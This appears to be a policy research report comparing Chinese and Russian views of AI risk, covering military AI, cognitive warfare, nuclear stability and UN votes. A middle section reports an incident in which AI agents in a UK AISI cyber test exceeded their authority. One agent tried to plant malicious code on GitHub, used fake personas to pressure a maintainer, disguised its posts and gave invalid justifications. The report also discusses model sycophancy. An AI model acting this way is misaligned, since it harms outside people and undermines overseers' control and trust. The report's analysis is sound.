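But Chinese writers think AI is transforming war and see it as a chance for China to leap from behind into the lead. Russian writers fit AI into older ideas about military power and see it more as a threat than an opportunity. Two of the seven Russian assumptions, on nuclear stability and national sovereignty, have no equivalent among the six Chinese ones. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's position as a rising power may explain the difference. They conclude that the two countries do not yet share a paradigm, although their views could converge as Russia relies more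 on Chinese technology and China seeks lessons from Russia's war.

Puranen and Kukkola asked how AI changes military power, so their study is a better guide to what military writers expect from AI than to what they fear. Military journals are also a poor guide to what armed forces are ordered to prepare for. In the 2010s, Russian theorists grew more interested in psychological warfare, but the defence ministry kept preparing for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence.

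### Intelligentised warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describes its modernisation as three stages. Mechanisation gave it modern tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatisation connected them through networks. In the third stage, intelligentisation, AI interprets the data and helps to control the weapons. War in this third stage is "intelligentised warfare". An attack might go like this:

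1. Satellites, drones and radars send back more data than any staff could read.
2. AI combines the data and picks out likely targets.
3. A decision-support system offers the commander several plans and estimates how each would turn out.
4. The commander chooses one, perhaps with changes.
5. Unmanned weapons carry it out together, and their sensors supply new data for the next round.

The side that completes these steps faster can act before its opponent understands what is happening. The human decision at step 4 soon becomes the slowest part, so an army that wants more speed will be tempted to shorten it.

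Chinese officials say war is only in the earliest phase of this change. The Chinese authors Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, whom Puranen and Kukkola cite, predicted in 2021 that autonomous drones and small swarms would join wars around 2050, and that artificial general intelligence would command whole formations in the distant future. They wrote before ChatGPT was released, and their dates now look too late.

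It is hard to tell how much of this the PLA can already do. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 for the American think tank RAND, found many reports of units using AI in logistics and training, but only conceptual discussions of faster battlefield decisions and cooperating weapons. Procurement requests suggest more progress. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) cites an analysis of thousands of these requests, which found that the PLA was prototyping AI for targeting, cyber operations and undersea tracking. Requests to buy systems don't show whether the systems work, but the articles may also understate the PLA's progress, because it has good reason to keep its best systems out of journals.

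Xi Jinping wants faster progress. In July 2026 he told the Politburo that the PLA should gradually build an "intelligent military system", as Varma (2026) reported in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*. In November, Zhang Xicheng (2026) wrote in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, published in the armed forces' official newspaper, PLA Daily, that failing to respond to intelligentisation was itself the greatest risk, a belief that will lead anyone who holds it to accept a lot of danger from the technology.

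### Cognitive operations

Chinese military writers also want to use AI on people's minds. A cognitive operation is meant to change how an opponent perceives, thinks and decides. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the method from PLA Daily articles, and it looks much like online advertising:

1. Collect data on a population, such as what people read and buy.
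2. Sort people into groups and work out what moves each group.
3. Use language models and deepfakes to produce suitable messages, which the articles compare to ammunition.
4. Get recommendation algorithms to put the messages on the right people's screens.
5. Keep going until opinions, and then behaviour, begin to change.

Cognitive warfare mainly targets an enemy's top decision-makers, but also whole populations, according to Puranen and Kukkola. In 2026 Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal China Military Science that cognitive warfare would be the basis of advanced combat capability. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA published Sizov's (2026) report on Zhu's article.

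This closely resembles what the state security minister, Chen Yixin, accuses hostile forces of doing to China. PLA writers fear it as well, and some cited by Wang and colleagues worry that AI-made disinformation could disrupt the army's own strategic judgement. The articles Takagi summarises explain how to reach people, but give little reason to think the messages would change many minds. Unlike an advertiser, who can count sales, an army would struggle to tell whether its deepfakes had weakened a country's will to fight or whether the country was tired of the war anyway.

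### What Chinese officers think could go wrong

PLA writers discuss problems with data in more technical detail than any other danger. China has not fought a major war for decades, so its engineers have few real examples for training AI systems. Wang and colleagues found that PLA writers complain particularly about data for air combat and underwater operations. An enemy can also supply false data, such as fake signals, maps and videos. Some writers conclude that AI may change the fog of war without removing it. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), a PLA Daily article on uncertainty in command, argues that AI has hidden the uncertainty in every link of the chain.

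Xi's removal of many senior officers is another source of bad data, though PLA Daily does not connect it with AI. By August 2026, only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, were filled. Lim argues that frightened officers will exaggerate how ready their units are, and that decision-support systems will then learn from the exaggerations. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those for tracking submarines, would be affected much less.

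Lim searched about 57,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 340 linked AI to data quality and related problems, and mentions of data fabrication rose from six in 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. None connected officers' reasons for lying with the quality of military AI. Lim tried several wordings, though a keyword search can miss indirect references. Chinese officers may well see the problem, since the Commission's own disciplinary rules warn against "fabricated training results", but they could hardly blame Xi's purges for it in the Commission's newspaper.

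Even with good data, AI can give a commander bad advice. PLA writers worry about "information cocoons", in which the system keeps showing officers the same kind of evidence and they overlook everything else. In June 2026 PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, the tendency of some models to tell users what they want to hear. The newspaper blamed training on human feedback (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). A sycophantic model might give a commander who already favours an attack an intelligence assessment that supports it.

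Of the dangers PLA writers discuss, sycophancy most resembles the early steps of the loss-of-control argument. Developers want accuracy but reward approval, so the model learns to give answers that people approve of. Unlike the model in that argument, a sycophantic model does not resist correction, but officers may never notice that it needs correcting.

Researchers disagree about how much PLA writers worry about escalation. Takagi, a Japanese colonel, read roughly 370 PLA Daily articles on military theory from 2023. The dangers he found included unmanned weapons that escape control, unintended first strikes, and fighting that moves faster than political leaders can decide. Wang and colleagues, who covered the following year and a half, found little on escalation or uncontrolled AI.

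They read different things, which is probably part of the explanation. Many of the journals in the RAND review are technical, and an engineer writing for *Tactical Missile Technology* is focused on improving missiles. Takagi counts the articles on each military use of AI but not those on each danger, so it is hard to know how common the warnings were. Wang and colleagues add that the PLA may discuss escalation in classified journals or leave the subject to civilians.

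Some Chinese writers even think AI could make escalation easier to control. Pang Hongliang of the PLA's National Defence University expects autonomous weapons to make the use of force cheaper and therefore more common. But he also thinks great powers could fight limited wars mainly with robots, at sea or in deserts, where few people would die. This seems too hopeful. A country that lost its robots would still have to choose between giving up and sending people, and it might attack the enemy's command centres well before that.

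PLA writers say little about AI loosening the party's political control over the army. Civilian regulators test chatbots for adherence to "core socialist values", but Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making military AI "politically reliable". The army may assume that any system it uses will already meet the party's requirements. That assumption would be risky, because a system could give politically acceptable answers and still make poor decisions about when to fire.

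### Reflexive control and "mental war"

Russian writers approach AI with their own theory of manipulation, called reflexive control. This Soviet idea from the 1960s means feeding an opponent premises that lead him to the decision you want. For example, a general who wants the enemy to move its reserves north first studies how the enemy commander thinks, then supplies evidence that this particular commander will believe, such as dummy tanks, radio traffic and a "lost" order. The commander concludes that an attack is coming in the north and moves the reserves there, thinking the decision was his own.

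AI could help a general study an enemy commander and fake the information that misleads him. If the commander relies on an AI system, the general can try to fool the system instead. Russian theory therefore gives officers good reason to worry about their own AI, and Russian writers imagine autonomous robots that are supposed to resist manipulation.

"Mental war" is a much broader idea. Andrei Ilnitsky, then an adviser to Russia's defence minister, popularised the phrase in 2021. He argued that ordinary wars destroy soldiers and infrastructure, while a mental war destroys a society's understanding of itself, and that the effects may appear only a generation later. Puranen and Kukkola cite his later warning about information technologies that work as weapons of mass destruction against "mental activity". The idea is a military version of the complaint that foreign chatbots spread foreign values.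 It is also almost impossible to disprove, because its supporters can always say that the damage has not appeared yet.

### AI and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to hit back after an enemy's first strike. Russia protects this ability partly by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find. Russian writers fear that AI could help an enemy find them. Accurate conventional missiles could then destroy most of them, and missile defences could stop the rest. Writers in the debates that Puranen and Kukkola studied think AI makes both this "disarming" strike and a "decapitating" strike on the country's leaders realistic. This would undermine strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first.

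An attacker would have to find almost every launcher and submarine at nearly the same moment, because even a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. AI does not make that easy, but Russian planners cannot be sure what American AI can find. Their fear, justified or not, could lead them to put missiles on higher alert.

### What the war in Ukraine has changed

Before 2022 some Russian theorists thought information and psychological pressure were replacing armed force as the centre of war. The invasion of Ukraine turned attention back to winning a large conventional war, and one Russian writer called the conflict a "watershed war" that contradicted earlier theory.

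According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*, Ukraine's wartime use of AI, with support from American companies, also led Russia to speed up its own work on command systems, drones and air defence. In April 2025 Putin called for protected Russian AI software in the armed forces' automated command systems. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, quotes him but judges that Russia's AI sector is still behind.

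The fighting depended on AI much less than the theory suggests. Wang and colleagues noted that people still flew most of the drones by hand and that the drones did not coordinate with one another. In 2025, Puranen and Kukkola called AI "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" in the war. Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to use more AI, since a drone that finds its own target does not need a radio link.

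### A false alarm

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Suppose an AI system now reports an attack with 97 per cent confidence. It has already combined the satellite and radar data, so the officer on duty has little independent evidence to check.

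| Part of the danger | Chinese military writing | Russian military writing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI mistakes something harmless for missiles | Covered well: scarce data, invented answers, errors no human would make | Covered in part: some work on AI risks, but also claims that AI can decide on incomplete information |
| An enemy has fed it false signals | Covered well | Covered well, since manipulation is central to Russian theory |
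| Officers trust the alarm too much | Covered well: sycophancy, "information cocoons" | Less prominent |
| Leaders have only minutes to decide | Raised in 2023, but rare in the later RAND review | Mostly raised as a fear of losing the missiles to a real attack |
| The other side sees the reaction and prepares to fire | Rare | Less prominent |

The Russian column is less certain because it depends heavily on one study. Russian officers do examine AI's faults. *Methodology for assessing risks of artificial intelligence technologies application*, by Nikolaev and Abramov (2025), both from a Russian military university, discusses how to assess the risks of using AI in the analytical work of military headquarters.

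Still, the fear of a disarming strike could make a false alarm more dangerous. A country that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has a reason to fire them first. It will also want a sensitive warning system, because missing a real attack would be disastrous, but a more sensitive system produces more false alarms. The Russian debate is therefore mostly about false alarms.

Chinese writers would probably understand better why the officer believed the machine, but they focus too much on what happens inside their own headquarters. If China put its nuclear forces on alert because of the alarm, American satellites might detect the movement, and American officers would have to decide what it meant. Wang and colleagues suggest escalation as a subject for US-Chinese talks, which could also show whether the PLA has thought about this in private.

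The AI system in this example is mistaken, but it has no unwanted goal and hides nothing, so an officer with time and other evidence could overrule it. A system that had learned to conceal its errors from its testers would be harder to deal with, and the surveys of both literatures report very little about that possibility.

### Why do they want humans in charge?

Chinese military writers regularly insist that a human commander must make the final decision. They might want this because they fear accidents or because they want to protect the commander's authority. If they mainly fear accidents, they should accept less human control as machines become more reliable, but if they mainly care about authority, they should want humans in charge even when the machine is better.

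There is good evidence for the first explanation. PLA Daily has warned that humanoid combat robots could cause accidents and "indiscriminate killings", according to Dang's *China’s military mouthpiece warns of ‘moral pitfalls’ of humanoid fighters*. Some of the articles Takagi read present human control as temporary. In these articles, humans will dominate the battlefield for the foreseeable future because AI is not yet good enough, and one line of argument is that AI will eventually take over most battlefield decisions.

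But the newspaper usually argues from responsibility. A PLA Daily article from December 2026, *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, calls human judgement in war irreplaceable partly because people bear the ultimate responsibility. That reason would apply even if a machine never made a mistake, because an algorithm can't be held legally responsible. The article therefore supports the second explanation.

Lim counted 45 PLA Daily articles asserting the commander's final authority in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of that increase reflects the newspaper's coverage of AI and command, which roughly tripled over the same period, so it is weak evidence of growing alarm. Operational arguments outnumbered arguments about party control by more than 20 to 1, but Lim points out that an officer can use operational arguments to defend the officer corps against algorithms or politicians.

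Lim suspects that Xi wants AI to make up for commanders he does not trust, which would conflict with the position of the army's newspaper, PLA Daily. The distrust is plausible, but the paper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so officers are unlikely to use it to resist him. More probably, Xi wants both AI and officers he can hold responsible for what it does.

Officials also use warnings about AI to criticise the United States. In March 2026, when asked about American operations in Venezuela and Iran, a spokesman for China's defence ministry warned that unrestricted military AI could lead to loss of control and bring scenes from *The Terminator* to life. In the ministry's English version, he adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". That sentence is absent from the Chinese original, in which he says only that humans should take the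 lead in military uses of AI.

Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian military writers usually give AI a supporting role in command and are unenthusiastic about merging human and machine judgement. These writers also predict fully autonomous combat robots, though some thought these would take 10 to 15 years to develop. This is too little evidence to show whether fear of accidents or concern for authority matters more in Russia.

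For China, concern about authority and responsibility seems to explain the official formula better than worries about reliability do, though those worries explain much of the technical writing. Both motives support human control of nuclear launch, since no leader wants a machine to make that decision, and Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should make it. The motives lead to different policies on drones, because a commander who releases a swarm has used his authority even if nobody approves each target. An army that cared only about authority could therefore allow much autonomous killing. PLA Daily discussed an intermediate case in July 2025, when it considered how humanoid robots might get permission to fire on a living target that a human had verified, as Baptista reported for Reuters.

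## Do the two ways of seeing AI danger conflict?

The two views conflict only in part. They support many of the same precautions, and a government can hold both, as China's does. They conflict when a precaution requires one state to let another examine its AI systems or to believe another's account of an accident.

| | Information security | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Hostile states, foreign suppliers, criminals and domestic opponents who use AI | The AI system itself, even if its developer meant well |
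| What is at risk | The state's stability, networks and technological independence, and what its citizens believe | People in any country, and in the worst case humanity |
| How harm happens | Someone spreads banned content, breaks into a network or cuts off supplies | The system acts in ways nobody intended, and people fail to notice or cannot stop it |
| Who should act | Security agencies, regulators and domestic developers | The developer first, then outside testers and regulators |
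| What counts as success | Foreigners cannot manipulate, penetrate or switch off the country's systems | People can correct or stop any AI system, whoever built it |

A domestic chatbot that obeys the censors perfectly would count as a success for information security. It might also pass every test for loss of control, since it does what its developers intend. Preventing loss of control therefore does not protect people from a government that uses obedient AI against them.

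### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a cybersecurity test of how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had been attacking a real software project.

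AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

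In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented people to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the puzzle, and later agents found and used its accounts.

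AISI found no resulting harm. Its staff had deliberately turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access, so no agent had to break out of a sandbox. They ended every run within an hour of the alert. This was a failure of control but not a full loss of control, because people could still stop the agents.

The test's design can't explain all of the misbehavior either. Some prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the puzzle by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

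*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes a recreation of the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

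### If the project had been Russian or Chinese

Suppose the maintainer had lived in Novosibirsk or Hangzhou. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, three days before AISI noticed it. During those days the maintainer would have seen only strangers with false names pushing malicious code. The local security agency might later have learned that the attack came from a British government body running an American model with its safety filters off.

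An official trained to think about information security would probably call this a foreign cyberattack. Spies use false identities too, and a government caught spying might well blame a faulty machine. The 2015 treaty between Russia and China would support that reading, since it lists only deliberate threats. A Chinese official would at least have a second category, because the country's internet regulator now lists agents that attack outside systems during safety tests. But in September China's state security minister named Claude Mythos as a sign of growing cyber danger, so his ministry might not have considered the innocent explanation first.

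The best evidence for the British account would be AISI's instructions to the agent, which included no order to deceive anyone. The agent's own reasoning would be less useful, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications were often invalid. Neither record would persuade an investigator who suspected AISI of editing it.

The maintainer's nationality would hardly matter to someone worried about loss of control. AISI (2026) treated the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. This raises the questions of why the model attacked, why nobody noticed for three days, and whether it would attack again.

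The two diagnoses lead to different responses. Russia or China might block American models, move its programmers from GitHub to a domestic site, protest to the British government, or retaliate. AISI is tightening its controls on internet access, building monitoring that can block an agent while it runs, and checking that tasks can be solved the intended way, while Anthropic would have to work on the model itself.

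Each set of responses would leave some dangers unaddressed. A Russian ban on Claude would not have protected the Russian project, because the agent ran on AISI's machines and reached its target through a public website. Domestic models would not remove the danger either, since Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in models from several developers. But better training for Mythos 5 would not stop a real intelligence agency from attacking the same project.

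Some precautions would help whichever diagnosis was right:

- Maintainers can review code from strangers, and open suspicious files only in an isolated environment. People did both in July, and AISI credits them with preventing worse outcomes, although in several cases the margin was narrow.
- Testers can restrict an agent's internet access to the sites it needs.
- Operators can keep logs that nobody is able to alter. These would show developers what went wrong and help an innocent government prove that it had not ordered an attack.
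- Whoever runs the agent can warn the victims quickly. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to notify users and remove what the agent had left behind. A foreign government would probably also want to hear directly from London.

A country can restrict its own agents and protect its own software without trusting anyone, but the last two precautions work between rivals only if the other side believes what it receives.

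### Does a fear of losing control help cooperation?

Governments that want tight control over their societies arguably have good reason to fear AI that nobody controls, so Russia and China might take that risk more seriously than governments that give their citizens and companies more freedom.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, give a more careful version. Securitisation usually concerns threats to the survival of one state. "Macrosecuritisation" concerns threats to a much larger group, such as humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the national kind can lead to the global kind, roughly as follows:

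1. A government sees that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon, or could become hard to control. Either would threaten its monopoly on the use of force.
2. It acts to protect itself, for example by making developers limit what their models can do in biology.
3. Other countries become safer too, although that was not the aim.
4. Governments find that some of the danger remains, because it comes from abroad, and negotiate about that part.

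Their precedent is biological weapons. States gave up their programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended its programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries.

The Biological Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent because a shared interest was enough to produce a treaty. However, that interest did not ensure that every country complied. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

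The argument also doesn't fit Russia. If a general desire for control led governments to worry about runaway AI, Russian leaders should discuss it about as often as Chinese leaders do, but they discuss it much less. Chinese leaders' concern probably owes more to the country's scientists and leading AI companies than to a desire for control that both governments share.

Fear can also make a government build faster. Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Beijing's anxieties about falling behind in technology and about the regime's security help this language spread. A government that uses fear this way will have trouble telling the same officials and companies to slow down.

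### How it gets in the way

The opposite argument is that security agencies make poor partners because they are secretive, distrust foreigners and want power for themselves. All three objections have some merit, though the one about secrecy is the weakest.

A government that treats AI failures as state secrets prevents everyone else from learning from them. But a government security body can be open about a failure if its government lets it. AISI, for example, published its report on 4 August, a week after discovering the attack. It may have found this easier because the model came from an American company and nobody was hurt.

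An inspector who can check a model for deception can also learn where it is weak, so a state has reason to be careful about whom it lets in. Seeing AI danger as a matter of information security makes this problem worse, because foreign access then counts as a danger in itself. Chinese officials already accuse other countries of publishing false test reports about Chinese models.

AI safety researchers want people to be able to stop a dangerous system. A government may want that power for itself and be alarmed if a foreigner has it. A remote off switch on an American model used in Russia would be the foreign-held "button" that Putin has warned about, even if engineers had installed it only for safety. Both sides can therefore agree that AI must remain "under human control" without settling which humans should have the switch.

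Security competition could also make loss of control more likely. In a security dilemma, a step that one state takes to protect itself looks threatening to another, which responds in kind. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes such a dilemma between the United States and China. ChatGPT's success made Beijing fear that it was losing ground in technology and strategy, and that its ideology and regime were under threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect such competition to make states less cautious and agreements harder to reach. At the extreme, a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop the rival from finishing a decisive AI system first.

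In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then argue against it. If neither country races to build AGI, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had.

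Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the payoffs are wrong because racing endangers the winner too. The winner might lose control of its AGI, or its rivals might start a war to stop it from finishing. Suppose these dangers cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, and each country's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. A country that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too (3 instead of 2). But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (1 instead of 0).

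Both governments must fear loss of control, and each must also believe that the other fears it enough to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it implausible that a rival is certain to race, and argue that a state can influence what its rival does. That was easier to believe in 2025 than after the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, reported in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that neither side agreed to slow down, and that Trump said afterwards he still meant to outpace China. Beijing is no keener to slow down. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for China and expects Beijing to reject any pause shaped by American companies.

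Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend that governments treat AI as a risk to manage instead of a threat to defeat. Talk of threats usually involves an enemy and urgent, exceptional measures, while talk of risk leads to monitoring, safety margins and ordinary regulation. Their evidence is 25 American texts, which can show how officials and experts speak but not whether gentler language produces more cooperation. The distinction is still useful for reading the Chinese regulator's list, which includes both agents that break out of their test environment, a risk two rivals can both manage, and "tech hegemony", an accusation against one of them.

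Treating AI as a security matter therefore seems to make it easier for a state to take precautions at home, but harder to take those that depend on outsiders, such as a promise not to race.

### Does "safety" include censorship?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese technology companies signed an AI safety pledge that included red-teaming, which means asking a model difficult questions to see whether its answers are safe. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took this as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers about safeguards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

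Alex Colville of the China Media Project objects that ten of the 17 companies also contributed to the standards under which Chinese regulators test chatbots for violations of "core socialist values". Those standards also require red-teaming, so a company that promises to red-team its models may be promising to look for dangerous behaviour, forbidden opinions, or both.

Colville's more serious point is that censorship is itself one of the dangers. Some AI safety researchers see a catastrophic risk in AI helping authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. On this view, a joint declaration in favour of "safe AI" could do harm by giving Chinese censorship some international respectability.

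But governments can agree on narrow technical risks without agreeing about values, and Colville himself thinks scientists and policymakers are right to discuss catastrophic risks. ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who sees "meaningful room for cooperation" on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological misuse, major model failures and loss of human control. Cooperating on these risks doesn't require a common position on Taiwan or free speech, or much goodwill. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that Washington can have a national security interest in AI safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down.

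*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui, McGurk and Singer, 2025) considers whether joint research in different areas would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that both shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI may be suitable for cooperation.

Choosing subjects for cooperation carefully also helps avoid aiding censorship. A method that makes a model follow its developer's instructions more reliably could help prevent loss of control, but it could equally help a censor keep the model quiet about Taiwan. A common procedure for reporting that an agent has attacked an outside system would be of little use to a censor.

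The reply to Colville works best when an agreement describes behaviour precisely. "An AI agent gained access to a computer outside its test environment" means much the same in Beijing as in Washington, while "harmful content" does not. The reply works badly for deepfakes and disinformation, where governments share a technical problem but disagree about which statements are false. Negotiators would do better to leave those topics out of a first agreement than to hide the disagreement behind the word "safety".

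It is harder to say whether Russia would accept this approach, because its officials have said so little about technical failures. Anna Abramova of MGIMO and Danil Kerimi, who studied Russia's securitisation of AI, both know the Russian debate and are listed as contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the Chinese-led report that warned of a danger to human survival. The report also blames export controls and a "zero-sum game mindset" for making countries less willing to cooperate. Listed contributors may only have sent comments, so the list is weak evidence of Abramova's and Kerimi's views and no evidence of the Kremlin's.

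### The United States does it too

American officials also treat AI as a national security contest. Trump has repeatedly said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

American concerns about Chinese models can closely resemble Russian and Chinese concerns about American ones. In its June 2026 report on Chinese AI, CNAS divides the risks into three domains. The "kinetic" domain covers military power, hacking and possible help with biological weapons. The "cognitive" domain covers censorship, surveillance, espionage and influence campaigns, and the "economic-technological" domain industrial dominance and dependence. The risks in the last two domains would fit easily into the information-security treaties that Russia and China have signed.

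The resemblance is only partial, because CNAS does not propose that officials decide what a chatbot may say about history. It wants the American government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each release of an advanced Chinese model, warn users about weaknesses, set up a classified testing programme and share information with allies. But none of its six recommendations involves talking to the Chinese government.

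CNAS acknowledges that some of the dangers come with any capable AI that lacks adequate safeguards, but attributes the most significant ones to China's political system. It also complains that Western researchers have focused on American models and given Chinese developers "a free pass". The July incident is a good reason to keep studying American models too, since the two models that attacked strangers on the internet came from California.

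CNAS wants to judge Chinese models by what they can do, regardless of how far they trail American ones, and this idea could help both countries. A model that can attack a power grid is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. Chinese officials could apply the same test to American models, and the two governments could then compare which abilities worry them without first deciding who is ahead.

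American government documents on AI danger differ in emphasis. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Military themes accounted for 10.67 per cent of the passages they coded in the Commission's report and 1.60 per cent of those in the order. For regulation, the figures were 3.34 and 20.32 per cent. A national security commission was always likely to write more about the military, so the differences reflect each body's job as much as its beliefs.

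The same division can appear within one administration, even in one official's statements. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned the UN Security Council in September 2025 that misused AI could reinforce "systems of political control and social engineering". A year later he said he most wanted to discuss "avoiding shared risks" with China.

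## Which international AI rules do Russia and China support or oppose?

Russia and China support UN bodies that study and discuss AI, and both have joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in July 2026. They differ most over weapons, where Russia votes against resolutions that China supports or does not oppose. Very few of the measures either government favours would let an outsider examine an AI system.

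### The record since 2023

The table lists UN General Assembly votes in the order for, against, abstaining. REAIM is a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Date | Text | Russia | China | United States | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | No invitation | Endorsed | Endorsed | About 60 states |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Absent | Signed | Signed | 28 states and the EU |
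| Dec 2023 | UN resolution 78/241, autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained | For | 152–4–11 |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution 78/265, safe AI for development (US proposal) | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | No vote |
| Jul 2024 | UN resolution 78/311, AI capacity-building (Chinese proposal) | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | No vote |
| Sep 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | No invitation | Did not endorse | Endorsed | About 60 states |
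| Dec 2024 | UN resolution 79/239, military AI | Against | For | For | 159–2–5 |
| Feb 2025 | Paris AI summit statement | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | About 60 states |
| Aug 2025 | UN resolution 79/325, scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | No vote |
| Feb 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 35 states |
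| Feb 2026 | Appointment of the UN scientific panel | For | For | Against | 117–2–2 |
| Jul 2026 | WAICO founding agreement | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | 29 states, later 38 |
| Nov 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | 6 states, 10 companies |

Only the WAICO agreement is a treaty. The resolutions are recommendations and the summit texts are political promises, so a government can support them without taking on legal obligations. A vote against is usually more informative, because a government gains little by standing almost alone unless it cares about the outcome. The blanks in Russia's column are less informative. The hosts in The Hague and Seoul did not invite Russia, so we can't infer what it thought of the texts from its missing signature.

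The United States changed its position the most. It supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons, then joined Russia in opposing the December 2025 one. The two countries also opposed a 2025 resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. A split with the West on one side and Russia and China on the other describes the 2023 votes much better than the 2026 votes.

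### Why Russia votes no on weapons

Russia's case against new rules on autonomous weapons has changed little in years of UN talks:

1. The laws of war already apply to every weapon. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever they fire.
2. States already have a duty to check whether a new weapon can be used lawfully.
3. The people who order an attack remain responsible for it, so a machine does not create a gap in the law.
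4. Governments have not agreed on what a fully autonomous weapon is, and a ban would therefore be premature. It might also stop the development of weapons that hit their targets more accurately.

Hardly anyone disputes that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but they assume that a person is making a judgement. A commander has to call off an attack if it would kill too many civilians, but the law does not specify how much the commander must know about a target that software picks an hour after launch. Many states therefore want to ban the weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest, for instance by limiting where and for how long they may operate. Russia says each state can decide for itself what human control requires.

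Russia also objects to holding talks on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly. It wants to keep them within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with about 130 parties, whose expert group on the subject works by consensus. Russia argues that the major military powers all belong to the convention, that a treaty without them would achieve little, and that parallel talks would split the effort.

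This argument has some merit. Supporters of a ban on landmines left the same forum in the 1990s and wrote their own treaty, which Russia, China and the United States never joined. Five European states on or near Russia's border decided to leave the treaty in 2025. But even without those three powers, the ban has led many armies to give up a weapon they once considered normal.

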